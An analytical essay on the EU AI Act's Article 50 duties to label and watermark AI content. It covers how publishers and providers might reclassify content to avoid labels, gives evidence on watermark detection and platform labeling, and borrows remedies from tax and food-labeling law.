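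- **True claims with AI images:** participants in the groups with labels believed these less often. The coefficients of the published statistical model imply a drop of roughly five percentage points.
- **False claims with human-made images:** participants in the groups with labels believed these more often, by roughly three points on the same calculation.
- **True claims with human-made images:** the labels made no detectable difference.

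Overall, participants who saw labels were very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. This result depends on the study's even mix of posts. Labels helped only with false claims that had AI images, so they would help more in a feed where such posts are common and harmless AI images are rare. In a feed full of old photographs with false captions, they could do more harm than good.

The experiment has other limits. Höltervennhoff and colleagues couldn't find enough true posts with AI images, so they took false ones and rewrote the captions. Participants also knew they were supposed to spot false claims, which people scrolling through a feed usually aren't trying to do. Altay and Gilardi looked for a similar effect on unlabeled headlines and found none. The finding for human-made images therefore needs repeating, ideally on a real platform.

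About 76% of participants still wanted the labels on real platforms, and 13.5% did not. In the group where every AI image had a label, 67.3% said they had noticed AI images without one. The question may have prompted that answer, but the result suggests that many of them suspected ordinary photographs of being AI-generated.

That suspicion can also hurt honest publishers. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program that advised the drafters of the Code, warned that deepfake labels may remind people that deepfakes exist and make them less willing to share good journalism. The Nielsen Norman Group, a design consultancy, found no difference in trust between AI images and stock photographs until a viewer suspected AI, according to Pipeline Mag's *AI Images Only Lose Trust Once Someone Suspects They're Fake* (2026), which itself carries an AI label. Viewers also suspected some of the real photographs.

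### What a missing label is worth

How much a reader should conclude from a missing label depends mainly on what share of AI items have one. Suppose a feed has 40 items made by AI and 60 made by people. If 30% of the AI items and none of the human-made ones are labeled, 28 of the 88 unlabeled items are AI-made, or about 32%. A reader who knew nothing about labels would have guessed 40% for any item, so a reader learns very little from a missing label.

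If 90% of the AI items have labels, only four AI items remain among 64 unlabeled ones, and the chance falls to about 6%.

Labels on human-made items make a label weaker evidence that an item is AI-made. Suppose that 40 of 100 items are AI-made and 90% of those have labels, but so do half of the 60 human-made items, because their makers used AI for trivial edits. Then 36 AI-made items and 30 human-made items have labels, so a labeled item is AI-made only about 55% of the time.

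| AI items with a label | Human-made items with a label | Chance that a labeled item is AI-made | Chance that an unlabeled item is AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 100% | 32% |
| 90% | 0% | 100% | 6% |
| 90% | 50% | 55% | 12% |
| 30% | 50% | 29% | 48% |

In the last row, a labeled item is less likely to be AI-made than an unlabeled one, because honest photographers label their retouched pictures while most people who post AI images don't label them.

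In general, if a is the share of items that AI made, c the share of those with a label, and f the share of human-made items with a label, the chance that an unlabeled item is AI-made is

a(1 − c) / [a(1 − c) + (1 − a)(1 − f)].

The chance that an unlabeled item is AI-made depends on AI's share of the feed as well as on how items are labeled. If 90% of AI items and no human-made ones are labeled, that chance is 6% when AI makes 40% of the feed and 47% when it makes 90%. As AI content becomes more common, an unlabeled item is therefore less likely to be human-made, even if compliance stays the same.

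These figures treat the unlabeled AI items as a random selection, which they probably aren't. Suppose four of the 40 AI items are forgeries, and the other 36 are harmless and true, as are all 60 human-made items. If only the 36 harmless AI items are labeled, coverage is 90%, but forgeries make up 6% of the unlabeled items, compared with 4% of all items. A reader who takes "labeled" to mean false and "unlabeled" to mean true is wrong about all 40 AI items.

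Under Article 50, a missing label can also have several lawful explanations. If our newspaper's council summary has no label, a reporter may have written it, or an editor may have checked an AI draft. Readers can't tell either case from one in which the newspaper left off a required label.

### Why silence doesn't reveal bad news

A classic argument in economics suggests that people should infer far more from silence than this. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom considered sellers who know how good their products are and can prove it at no cost.

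Suppose reporters at five newspapers write 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the articles, and AI writes the rest. Readers prefer articles written by reporters. If no newspaper publishes its figure, readers assume each one is at the average, 60%. The newspapers at 100% and 80% therefore gain by publishing theirs. Readers then work out that the remaining three average 40%, so the newspaper at 60% publishes too. The last two average 30%, so the one at 40% follows. The newspaper at 20% gains nothing by publishing, but readers can now infer its figure anyway.

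This argument doesn't work for AI content, which mostly fails to meet its conditions. If it did work, labeling laws would be unnecessary.

The newspapers have to be able to prove their figures. Readers can't check an AI share, so the newspaper at 20% could claim 100%. Once readers learn to doubt such claims, the newspaper at 100% gains less by making one.

Readers also have to know that a silent newspaper has the information. An editor may not know that a guest columnist used a chatbot, and as long as some newspapers are silent for reasons like this, readers can't assume that every silent newspaper is hiding something. Not all readers prefer human work, either. Someone who wants a quick summary of a council meeting may not care who or what wrote it, and a newspaper with many such readers has little reason to publish a figure.

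Even when the conditions hold, people tend not to be suspicious enough of silence. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021) ran laboratory games in which one player knew a number and could either reveal it truthfully or stay silent. Players with low numbers often stayed silent, and the other players guessed too high.

Grossman and Milgrom argue that sellers volunteer good news, so buyers take silence as a bad sign. An AI labeling law makes publishers disclose what many of them regard as bad news, so readers who trust the law will take a missing label as a good sign. When many publishers escape or ignore the law, those readers are worse off than readers who have never heard of it.

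### When firms label too much

Most of the gaming described so far avoids a label, but firms may also add labels they don't need if labeling is cheap and finding out whether a product needs a label is expensive.

Some American bakeries went further and changed their recipes to fit the label. A 2021 law required manufacturers to declare sesame as a major allergen from January 2023. Sesame seeds stick to equipment, so a bakery that makes sesame and plain buns on the same line has to clean it thoroughly to keep sesame out of the plain ones. Some bakeries instead added a little sesame flour to the plain buns and declared it. Olive Garden's breadsticks were among the products that gained sesame this way.

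The labels were accurate, and the FDA said adding the sesame was legal, although it made safe food harder to find. In the crossing model, the bakeries made a real change, but in the wrong direction. People with a sesame allergy had wanted the law so they could eat more foods with confidence, but some lost bread they had eaten for years.

Other labels listed allergens that were not in the recipe. In June 2024 the FDA warned Bimbo Bakeries, a large American bread maker, for listing sesame or tree nuts as ingredients in products that didn't contain them.

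California's Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986, produced unnecessary warnings on a much larger scale. Businesses with at least ten employees must warn people before exposing them to any of about 900 chemicals linked to cancer or reproductive harm. A business is exempt if it can prove the exposure is low enough. The penalty for a missing warning can reach $2,500 a day, and private citizens can sue and keep a share of it, but the law has no matching penalty for an unnecessary warning.

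Suppose a warning sticker costs a furniture maker $100 a year and testing its chairs costs $3,000. Selling untested chairs without the sticker carries a 2% chance each year of a $50,000 settlement, which averages $1,000 a year. The maker buys the sticker and never learns whether the chairs contain anything harmful. Customers who see the same sticker on chairs, lamps and parking garages can't use it to choose a safer chair.

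Until recently, a short version of the warning didn't have to name any chemical, so a business could use it without knowing of one. A California rule that took effect in January 2025 requires the short version to name at least one, which makes it harder to put the warning on everything as a precaution. Businesses have three years from that date to switch.

Publishers could also add AI labels to avoid the cost of checking. If few readers mind a label, it might cost our newspaper €2 per article, while finding out which tools a freelancer used might cost €10 of an editor's time. The newspaper would then label every freelance article. Unlike the bakeries, which added sesame, it wouldn't have to add any AI, because Article 50 doesn't forbid labeling content that doesn't need a label. A general notice that "AI may have assisted with articles on this site" might not satisfy the duty to label a particular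 article, but it would lead readers to ignore labels that do.

Over-labeling is therefore most likely where L is low, as it seems to be for advertisements, and evasion where L is high.

Platforms' software has also over-labeled content. Sekwenz cites a study of Covid-19 warnings on TikTok in which researchers examined videos by hand. They found that 37.3% of the videos contained harmless information but had a warning, while 7.7% contained harmful or misleading information and had none. Photographers complained of the same kind of error when Meta put "Made with AI" on retouched pictures.

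Unnecessary labels help people who post deepfakes. If half of the holiday photographs in a feed carry an AI label, a label on a fake video of the mayor no longer stands out, so the person who posted it loses little by complying with the law.

### Labels for human-made work

People want labels that certify their work as human-made, so the risk is false claims, rather than missing labels as with AI content. Whether such a label means anything depends on who checks and what they check.

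Not By AI, a private project, offers badges that creators can put on their websites if people made at least 90% of the content. The creator decides how to measure the 90% and whether the work meets it, so someone who had AI write half the words could count hours of human work instead and reach 95%.

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books in January 2025. Authors declare that they wrote the text themselves, apart from minor uses of AI such as checking spelling and grammar. The Guild lists the books in a public database and can act against misuse because it owns the mark. This makes lying riskier for authors, but the Guild still relies mainly on what they declare.

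YouTube instead relies on equipment for its "Captured with a camera" notice, an example given by Höltervennhoff and colleagues. The notice appears in a video's description if signed provenance metadata confirms that the content is authentic, so a creator can't get it just by ticking a box. But like an AI label, the notice describes only how the video was made. A recording of an actor dressed as the mayor can qualify, and perhaps so can a recording of an AI video playing on a good enough screen. A genuine recording loses the notice if an app strips the metadata before upload.

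Germani and Spitale object to the whole distinction between human and machine work. They point out that nobody labels a historian's book "Microsoft-Word-generated" because the software suggested some phrasing, and they argue that trust should rest on who checked the work and answers for it. A "human-made" mark doesn't show this, and an article would still qualify as human-made if the reporter invented a quotation without using AI.

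It is also unclear how much audiences respond to these marks. Pipeline Mag reports an August 2026 study in *Frontiers in Computer Science* in which an "AI-generated" watermark made images seem less authentic, while a "human-generated" label had no effect. Pennycook and colleagues did find an effect from a positive label, though theirs was about truth. When they stamped some false headlines as false and some true ones as true, participants were willing to share 26.9% of the unstamped false headlines, compared with 36.2% when only false headlines were stamped. Participants apparently stopped treating a missing stamp as approval.

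A human-made mark could do the same for origin, but only if nearly everyone who qualifies uses it. In the feed with 60 human-made items and 40 AI items, suppose 10% of the human-made items carry an honest mark. Of the 94 unmarked items, 43% are AI-made, hardly more than the 40% in the whole feed. If 90% of the human-made items carry the mark, 87% of the unmarked items are AI-made. Readers can then be fairly confident that an unmarked item is AI-made, but they will be wrong about the six unmarked human-made items, whose creators may not have heard of the mark or been able to afford it.

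If anyone can use the mark without a check, AI publishers will adopt it as readily as human ones. If a feed has 100 items, 60 of them human-made, and 90% of each group carries the mark, then 54 of the 90 marked items are human-made. That is 60%, the same share as in the whole feed, so the mark doesn't help readers identify human-made items.

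## Watermarks, detection tests and evidence of compliance

The value of a "human-made" mark depends on who checks it, as does the value of the marks that AI providers must add. Checking requires a test. If a rule lets the test result decide a product's category, a firm can pass by changing only the property the test measures, and only under the conditions in which someone runs the test. The firm doesn't have to change what the rule was meant to control.

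### "Light" cigarettes

From 1967, the US Federal Trade Commission measured the tar and nicotine in cigarette smoke with a machine that took a two-second, 35-milliliter puff once a minute. Manufacturers advertised the results and sold brands with low figures as "light".

Cigarette makers lowered the tar and nicotine figures in machine tests partly by punching tiny holes in the filter. The machine drew in air through the holes along with the smoke, so it collected less of both. Smokers cover some of the holes with their lips and fingers, and people who are used to a certain amount of nicotine puff harder or more often until they get it.

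In 2001 Martin Jarvis and colleagues estimated the nicotine intake of about 2,000 English smokers from saliva samples. In smoking-machine tests, the lowest-yield brands averaged 0.14 milligrams of nicotine per cigarette, 85% less than the 0.91 milligrams of the highest-yield brands. But people who smoked the lowest-yield brands took in about 1.17 milligrams per cigarette, only 11% less than the roughly 1.31 milligrams for people who smoked the highest-yield brands.

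The machine accurately measured what a cigarette produced when a machine smoked it. An inspector who repeated the test would have got the same low figure and found nothing wrong. The holes changed the product but barely changed what smokers inhaled, so the result was close to pure relabeling.

The FTC withdrew its support for the method in 2008. Since June 2010, US manufacturers have needed the FDA's permission to call a cigarette "light", "low" or "mild", and Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold.

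A watermark could similarly pass a test if the provider runs it on long, unedited answers in English. The results may be weak evidence of how well the watermark works on the short, edited texts in many languages that people come across.

### Undetectable bioengineered food

American food-labeling rules once defined a category by what tests could detect. A 2016 act requires companies to disclose bioengineered food, which roughly means food that contains genetic material modified in a laboratory. But the US Department of Agriculture's (USDA) 2018 rule excluded food if the modified material was undetectable. Covington's *Ninth Circuit Invalidates USDA's Exemption for Highly Refined Foods* (2025) gives oil and sugar from engineered crops as examples of excluded foods.

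A company could qualify for an exemption from the USDA's bioengineered food disclosure rule by showing that its refining process made the modified material undetectable or by testing the final product (Begley, Schultz and Howard, 2026, *USDA Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rulemaking Timeline Takes Shape*). On 31 October 2025, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, unanimously held that the exemption was unlawful. The court reasoned that modified material may still be in a food even if no test detects it (FDA Law Blog, 2025, *Ninth Circuit Sends USDA's Agricultural Marketing Service (AMS) Back to Drawing Board*).

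The court also noted that detection methods differ in sensitivity and that the USDA had not defined a sensitive enough one. Suppose an oil contains three parts per million of modified material. It would need a label under a test that detects one part per million, but not under a test that detects only ten or more. A company that can choose its test has a reason to choose the less sensitive one.

The old exemption is still in effect. Food Dive reports that in August 2026 a judge gave the USDA until the start of 2028 to rewrite the standard and refused its request for a delay to 2029. The judge also ruled that companies can't comply through QR codes alone.

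The exemption may also return in another form. The Ninth Circuit accepted that Congress had let the USDA decide how much of a bioengineered substance a food must contain to fall into the category. Begley and colleagues report that government lawyers then argued that the department's mistake was minor and that it could adopt the same rule again. If the USDA set a numerical threshold above the trace amounts in refined oil, the same bottles would stay unlabeled.

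Refined sugar from a genetically engineered beet is practically identical to other sugar, so shoppers who want to know how farmers grew the beet can't learn it from a test of the sugar. Those who care only about what they eat may not mind. AI marks are also about origin, and a text that no detector recognizes can still come from an AI system.

### Four requirements without numbers

Article 50(2) requires providers to make their AI output detectable with solutions that are effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, so undetectable output is not exempt and may be a breach. The table compares the European Commission's definitions with what signatories must show under the Code.

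| Requirement | Commission's definition | What the Code asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | The solution detects its own marks and lets people tell the provider's AI content from other content | People can access and understand the detection result | There is no numerical measure, and user studies are optional |
| Reliable | Results are accurate under normal conditions | Low error rates on varied content | There is no maximum error rate |
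| Robust | Results stay accurate after common alterations and deliberate attacks | The same error rates under those conditions | The provider chooses which attacks are plausible |
| Interoperable | Different providers' solutions work together | A common way to use watermark detectors by 2 February 2027 | Until then, common standards exist only for metadata |

The Code's version of "effective" is weaker than the Commission's. Under the Code, a detector that misses half of a provider's output but explains its results in plain language could count as effective. It should fail the separate reliability requirement, but the Code requires only a "high level" of reliability, and only as far as technically feasible.

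Ordinary handling can destroy marks, and people can remove them on purpose, so robustness matters a great deal. Providers also have more freedom to design their own test for robustness than for any other requirement.

Providers test their own solutions before launch and regularly afterward. The Code lets them use internal benchmarks and industry practice until recognized benchmarks exist, and hiring independent experts is optional. Garina notes that the Code set out how to comply before common evaluation standards had fully emerged.

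### How the choice of test changes the result

A provider can make a watermark look better or worse by choosing which texts to test. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text, the method on which Anthropic based Claude's watermark. The tests used two freely downloadable language models, 500 open-ended questions, 364 programming problems, and a detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unwatermarked texts.

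The detector caught 39% of the watermarked prose at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. At 400 tokens, it caught 59% on one model and 56% on the other. A provider that tested only the longer passages could report the higher figures even if most of its users asked for short answers.

Detection of computer code was close to chance at every length. The researchers assume that providers must make code detectable like any other output, but the Commission excludes source code from the marking duty. Under the Commission's interpretation, the poor result would not be a breach.

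These figures don't show how well the detectors for Claude or Gemini work. The companies may use different settings, and the researchers used a simple detector rather than the trained one that the open-source package also includes. No public tool lets outsiders run the same test on the companies' own systems.

Even a 1% false alarm rate can make a detector's flags misleading. Suppose 500 of 10,000 texts carry the watermark and all are 200 tokens long. At the measured rates, the detector would flag 195 watermarked texts and 95 others, so about a third of the flagged texts would be false alarms. *Watermarking* (2026) warns providers never to present a detector's score as the probability that AI wrote a text. It proposes a certificate, based on data the developers had not used, that would also list negative findings and conditions the evidence doesn't support.

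A common benchmark would not automatically solve the problem. Nemecek and colleagues point out that the available benchmarks use different measures, text lengths and attacks, so the same watermark could pass one and fail another. A provider free to choose its benchmark could run several and publish the best result.

The Code's exemption for "very short text" adds another boundary. Signatories have to watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, so a 140-word council summary may need no watermark. A provider could avoid watermarking by keeping its summaries just below the limit, although nobody has documented a provider doing this.

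Text in a file such as a PDF or Word document needs signed metadata and a watermark, while the same text in a chat window needs only the watermark. The Commission's exclusion for source code covers markup languages, but the Code lists HTML files among the formats that can carry metadata, so a regulator could argue that an article inside a web page still needs a mark.

### Detectors that recognize only their own marks

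A signatory's detector only has to recognize content from that signatory's own AI system. If it finds no mark, the text may still come from another company's system. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, explains that anyone checking for a watermark currently has to try each provider's system in turn.

Suppose our newspaper runs a reader's letter through 20 detectors to check whether it was written without AI. If each detector has a 1% false alarm rate and their errors are independent, a letter written entirely by the reader has an 18% chance of triggering at least one. Providers could lower that chance by requiring stronger evidence before a detector flags a text, but the detectors would then miss more AI text.

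The solutions due in February 2027 should make searching easier. Providers can adopt a standard way to send queries to one another's detectors, build a joint detector, or add a readable signpost that shows which detector to use. None of these would detect output from a system that adds no mark.

### Feasibility, cost and the state of the art

Article 50(2) also limits the four requirements to what is technically feasible, taking into account the type of content, the cost and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The European Commission treats feasibility as objective, so a small company can't use a lack of engineers as an excuse. But no provider has to use a technique that isn't yet available on the market.

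"State of the art" means what the field accepts as good practice, which doesn't have to include the latest research. This is somewhat circular, because the large providers strongly influence what becomes good practice. If ten of them leave a certain kind of output unmarked, an eleventh can argue that marking it would go beyond the state of the art.

Providers must keep up as the technology improves, but they may gain little from raising the standard themselves. Fábrega and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI did not add watermarks to ChatGPT in 2024, partly because people might have used it less. They recommend independent assessment of marking tools, which would help most where a provider has a commercial interest in an easy test.

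The Commission describes only narrow cases in which cost or limited benefit justifies a weaker mark or none. An AI system built into a car's navigation can rely on metadata alone if the car prevents the system's output from being sent elsewhere. Live content in video games or virtual reality may go unmarked if marking isn't feasible, users know AI made it, and nobody records or shares it. A video service could call itself "live" to qualify for this exception, but it would have to remove its save and share buttons.

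Watermarks work poorly on predictable text, so providers have a reason to switch them off when text is too predictable, and some may already do so. The cutoff would then be a category boundary set by the company that has to comply. According to Nemecek and colleagues, no company with a deployed watermark discloses whether it uses such a cutoff, where it sets it or how much of its output goes unwatermarked as a result.

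### When a person is first "exposed" to a mark

Article 50(5) requires providers and deployers to give people the required information no later than their first interaction or exposure. For a deepfake label, this means roughly when someone first sees the picture. For marks, the European Commission says in paragraph 77 of the Guidelines that the information is the detection result, and that "first exposure" occurs when a person who wants to verify the content opens the detection tool.

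If 10,000 people see an unlabeled AI picture of the mayor on a website and 50 of them check it, then on this reading the provider of the image generator owes information only to those 50. The other 9,950 have also seen the picture, but under the marking duty their first exposure happens only when they check it, which most of them never will.

Without this reading, providers would have to inform every viewer at first sight. People normally can't read the marks that software reads, so providers would have to put a visible label on everything their systems produced. Article 50(4) limits visible labels to deepfakes and certain texts, and that limit would then lose most of its meaning.

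However, this reading fits poorly with paragraph 143 of the same Guidelines. There the Commission says the duty covers every output and every person exposed to it. It describes exposure as a moment when someone is likely to come across the output and perceive the disclosure, and it applies this explanation to marks as well as labels. A court could use paragraph 143 to demand more from providers, though paragraph 77 is more specific.

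Paragraph 77 makes it more important whether content needs a visible label. If our newspaper's editor reviews the AI-written council summary, the summary no longer needs a label, and the provider's watermark may be the only remaining sign that AI wrote it. To find the watermark, a reader would have to suspect AI, guess which company's system wrote the summary and get access to that company's detector. For free-form text, the Code lets providers restrict access to verified experts until detection becomes more reliable, so an ordinary reader may be turned away.

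Platforms could check for marks on their users' behalf and display the result, but the AI Act doesn't require it.

### An audit of 50 image generators

Before the duty applied, many image generators added no mark. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, examined 50 popular generators available in Europe. They made at least two images with each, usually one of "a PhD student" and one of Donald Trump at McDonald's, and searched the files, the documentation and any available code for signs of marking.

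| Type of system | Number | Mark on at least some images | Visible label available |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own model and app | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Another company's model, used through its interface | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Models and apps on Hugging Face, a hosting site | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Another company's model under the app's own brand | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 19 (38%) | 9 (18%) |

Five of the 19 systems that marked images marked only some of them. The most common mark was metadata, which 12 systems used. Eight systems used invisible watermarks, and six of those did not tell users about them.

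Only four of the 50 systems automatically put a visible label on every image. Five others had labels that users could avoid by changing a setting or paying for a subscription.

Stability AI and Black Forest Labs provide watermarking software with some of their image models, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found no watermark in many apps that used those models. Article 50 now makes the app's provider responsible for marking the images.

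The audit measured practice before the rules applied, so it doesn't show that anyone broke them. It covered only images, and the available tools may have missed some proprietary watermarks. The researchers also counted the companies behind the apps as deployers, who must label deepfakes. The Commission's later Guidelines put that duty on whoever decides whether and how to use the system, which for a public app will often be the customer.

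Nemecek and colleagues ran their experiment after August 2026, but it could not replace an audit of the companies' products. Outsiders could directly check one of Anthropic's assurances, that the watermark inserts no hidden characters, and inspections so far are consistent with it. They could not check which settings the company uses or how often its detector is wrong.

### Whether platforms label AI posts

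Most people will learn of a file's mark only if a platform reads it. In 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labeled only about 30% of the posts.

The *Washington Post* ran a smaller test in October 2025 with a fake video from OpenAI's video generator, Sora. Reporters uploaded the file, which contained provenance metadata, to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about its origin, in a notice in the video's description.

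The reporters in both tests made the posts themselves, so they knew which ones came from AI without needing a detector. But the results depend on which tools the reporters used, and don't measure the share of all AI posts that platforms miss. The results also don't show violations of Article 50, which did not yet apply and doesn't require platforms to label other people's content.

A much larger set of figures comes from the EU database in which platforms report their reasons for restricting content. Sekwenz looked at entries about "synthetic media" from September 2023 to 28 April 2026.

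| Reported measure | Statements |
|---|---|
| Removal | 129.79 million |
| Demotion, which makes content less visible | 19.08 million |
| Labeling | 1.42 million |
| All statements about synthetic media | 153.14 million |

Labels therefore account for about 0.9% of the statements. Facebook and Instagram submitted almost 98% of the total, so the figures mainly reflect how Meta reports its decisions. Platforms said they had acted on their own initiative in 98% of cases, which suggests user reports played a small part.

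Sekwenz explains that the database counts statements, not separate posts, and doesn't establish that a platform acted because content was synthetic. The total could include an AI-made advertisement that Facebook removed because it was a scam. Platforms may also label content without reporting it there, and nobody has independently validated the records behind these figures. The snapshot ends before the labeling duties began. The figures therefore don't show that platforms label less than 1% of AI content.

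### Why a label or mark is missing

An audit that only counts missing labels can't show how many of them result from gaming. The table gives hypothetical examples of different causes and the evidence that would help identify each.

| What an inspector finds | Cause | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An AI summary that an editor has checked runs without a label | Lawful exemption | A record of the review |
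| An AI service shortens its summaries from 250 to 190 tokens to avoid watermarking them | Reclassification | Text lengths before and after, and the reason for the change |
| A generator marked an image, but the published copy has no metadata | Technical failure or removal | The original file |
| An app's maker never got around to adding marks | Neglect, and a violation once the duty applies | Test records and the app's launch date |
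| A newspaper knowingly publishes a deepfake without its label | Violation | The image file and the editors' messages |

The distinction affects what a regulator should do. More inspections could uncover the deepfake and better software could preserve the metadata, but neither would extend the Code's watermarking requirement to the 190-token summaries.

The audits so far mostly document marks that companies never added and labels that platforms failed to show. The 31 unmarked generators had no EU marking duty at the time, and the American newspapers that published undisclosed AI text had no duty to label it. Unlike the Chilean food studies, none of these studies compares the same products before and after a labeling rule, so none can show how much content firms have reclassified.

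### Enforcement so far

China began acting on missing labels before its current Measures took effect. In April 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China started a campaign against the misuse of AI, whose targets included services that failed to label AI content. In June it reported that the first phase had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, 960,000 pieces of content and 3,700 accounts. These totals also include other offenses, such as offering unregistered AI services or apps that digitally undress people, so they don't show how many cases involved labeling.

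In the EU, no fine under Article 50 has been reported in the four months since it began to apply. Before an authority can act on a missing label, it has to establish that AI made the content. That is harder when the content carries no mark.

Authorities can find out more than researchers can. Signatories must give them compliance documents on reasoned request, along with access to their marking and detection tools. An inspector can therefore run the detector on short summaries, translations or whatever else people use the system for, instead of relying on texts the provider chose. The public may never see the test results, because confidentiality rules protect trade secrets in the compliance documents.

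## How to write a rule that resists reclassification

To stop relabeling, legislators have to change the rule's wording. They will have to do so less often if they anticipate relabeling when they draft the rule.

Drafters choose early on when to settle what the law requires. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) calls a command a rule if officials work out its content before people act, and a standard if a court or regulator decides most of it afterward. Chile's limit of 10 grams of sugar is a rule. A duty to label any picture that would mislead people is mostly a standard, because nobody knows for certain which pictures it covers until someone publishes one and a court decides.

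A rule generally costs more to write than a standard but less to use, because publishers applying a standard have to predict what a court would say. Suppose a detailed rule costs €2 million to write and a standard costs €200,000, but each decision about whether to label something costs a publisher €5 under the rule and €50 under the standard. The rule is cheaper overall once publishers have made more than 40,000 decisions, which Europe's news sites might do in a few days. A separate rule would never recover its cost if it covered a question that comes up only twice a year, such as how to label a dead singer's AI double in an opera.

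Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to comply with the law if they can easily find out what it requires. That favors rules for publishers such as a local paper without a lawyer. A rule can be simple or detailed. "Label everything AI has touched" covers too much because it is simple, and legislators could just as well write a more detailed rule in advance.

Rules are easier to game than standards in one respect, because anyone can read the line beforehand and design a product to land next to it, as Chile's cereal makers did. But firms can also game standards when the outcome depends on something only they know. Article 50(2) allows for the cost of marking, and providers have a reason to exaggerate that cost because they know it better than regulators do. Under a rule such as "mark every image", they would gain nothing by exaggerating it. As rulings accumulate, publishers can also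 learn where a standard's line falls and aim for it.

Rules and standards work best together, with rules for common and easy cases and a backup standard for designs nobody foresaw. Many countries' tax laws already have such a standard.

### Anti-avoidance clauses

A general anti-avoidance rule lets a tax authority deny the tax benefit of an arrangement that follows the letter of the law, typically because the taxpayer set it up mainly to save tax. *The General Anti-Avoidance Rule* (Cowx and Kerr, 2024) tested whether such rules work by comparing how companies' tax avoidance changed in countries that introduced or strengthened one and in countries that did not. Avoidance fell by an economically significant amount after these changes, among both domestic and multinational companies. It fell most among companies that had previously avoided the most tax, and in countries where the taxpayer bears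 the burden of proof.

Governments often tighten several rules at once, so other reforms may explain part of the drop in tax avoidance. This is a bigger problem when a study covers only one country. *The effect of the general anti-avoidance rule on corporate tax avoidance* (Leung, Richardson and Taylor, 2019) followed 517 Chinese companies from 2006 to 2010 and found less avoidance after China's rule took effect on 1 January 2008. The paper attributes the drop to strict new legislation and the consolidation of Chinese tax law, and the anti-avoidance rule was only one part of those changes.

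Article 50 has no anti-avoidance clause. The closest thing is a sentence in paragraph 30 of the Guidelines, which concerns the duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot. The European Commission says that the "mere possibility for humans to intervene or review" the output should not be used to get around this duty. The sentence applies only to Article 50(1). If a bank's chat window shows the name "Anna" and AI writes every reply, customers must still be told that they are talking to AI, even if an employee could step in. The duty doesn't cover replies that a person, acting as the customer's main contact, has properly reviewed and sent, but this is the only exception. The Commission rejects cursory review of published text for much the same reason, but gives no general warning against circumventing the duties to mark and label content.

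A court might supply one. In *Emsland-Stärke* (2000), a German company exported potato products to Switzerland, collected EU export refunds, and sent the goods straight back. The Court of Justice held that a company can lose such a benefit if it met the formal conditions artificially in order to get the benefit, and the purpose of the rules was not achieved. It is unclear whether the Court would extend this from refunds to an unlabeled news summary.

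An express clause would give publishers more warning, but its test needs careful wording. A newspaper that hires a reporter to avoid an AI label has acted "mainly to avoid a label", and nobody should punish it for that. Cowx and Kerr found that avoidance also declined under "economic substance" rules, which broadly require a transaction to change something besides the tax bill. The equivalent for labels would be to check whether the publisher's step changed how the content was made, how well someone checked it, or what the audience would believe. Hiring the reporter passes this test, but moving the same AI text behind a "summarize this" button fails because it changes none of the three.

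This kind of rule creates uncertainty and longer disputes. A regulator has to guess what a newspaper would otherwise have published, which is harder than calculating what a company would otherwise have paid in tax. Publishers can also prepare a second motive by spending an hour on a memo saying that the button will "increase reader engagement". This is another reason to look at what changed for readers before looking at motives.

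### What the label should depend on

If a labeling rule depends on the tool or the amount of AI used, a publisher can change either and still deceive people, much as vape makers replaced nicotine with a closely related chemical. Basing the rule on what the audience would be misled about removes that option. The EU's definition of a deepfake already works partly this way. The Commission says an advertisement may show a real car on an AI-made background without a label if it doesn't mislead buyers about the car. But an AI picture that makes a product look better than it does in real life can be a deepfake.

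The difficulty is that somebody has to predict what people will believe. A cautious advertiser could test the picture on a few hundred viewers, but a newspaper with ten minutes to deadline can't. An advertiser could also get a favorable result by showing the picture on a large screen to attentive adults who have just read about AI fakes. A regulator should therefore run its own test under ordinary conditions, perhaps by showing the picture on a phone for three seconds.

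Most routine edits don't need case-by-case assessment, so legislators could spare publishers that work with a closed list of exempt edits. Anything not on the list would get no automatic exemption. The Commission's examples of standard editing are an open list, so a provider can argue that its new tool resembles one of them. EU law on food additives uses a closed list, so manufacturers may use only additives that appear on it. The drawback is that when a harmless new tool comes out, photographers have to wait for someone to add it to the list or else assess each picture themselves.

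A software company could also give a new tool an old name. If the list includes "cropping", the company might sell a "smart crop" that quietly fills one side of the frame with invented wall. The list should describe results ("removes part of the picture and adds nothing") and leave out product names.

Even a list of exempt edits written in good faith fails when several of them together make a picture of a charity collection look like a bribe. A rule can prevent this by treating the edits as a single change, as American courts do in tax cases when they treat a planned series of transactions as one. It should compare the first version with the last rather than add up every step, because an editor who brightens a picture by 10% and then undoes it has made two edits but changed almost nothing.

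Someone then has to keep the first version, but a newspaper that buys pictures from an agency may never have had it. A publisher could exploit this by having a freelancer make the early edits and calling the result the original. Requiring the publisher to ask the supplier for an earlier version would make that harder, though a freelancer who wants more work may say that none exists.

The fourth device is to cover close substitutes together, which follows from Weisbach's argument about them. The pipe tobacco tax shows what happens when a rule doesn't. A labeling rule should cover both the summary button and a spoken bulletin, for example. Article 50(4) covers published text and, separately, audio that would falsely appear authentic. If a newspaper has an obviously robotic voice read out an AI-written bulletin, listeners get no text and wouldn't mistake the voice for a person's. On a literal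 reading, the newspaper doesn't have to label the bulletin under either part.

A rule that treats words the same whether people read or hear them would solve this, but it would also cover more harmless uses, such as a robotic voice announcing road closures. Publishers would still look for another substitute, but one like a cartoon character singing the bulletin would be less convenient and might lose readers who only want the news.

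### Proof, testing and revision

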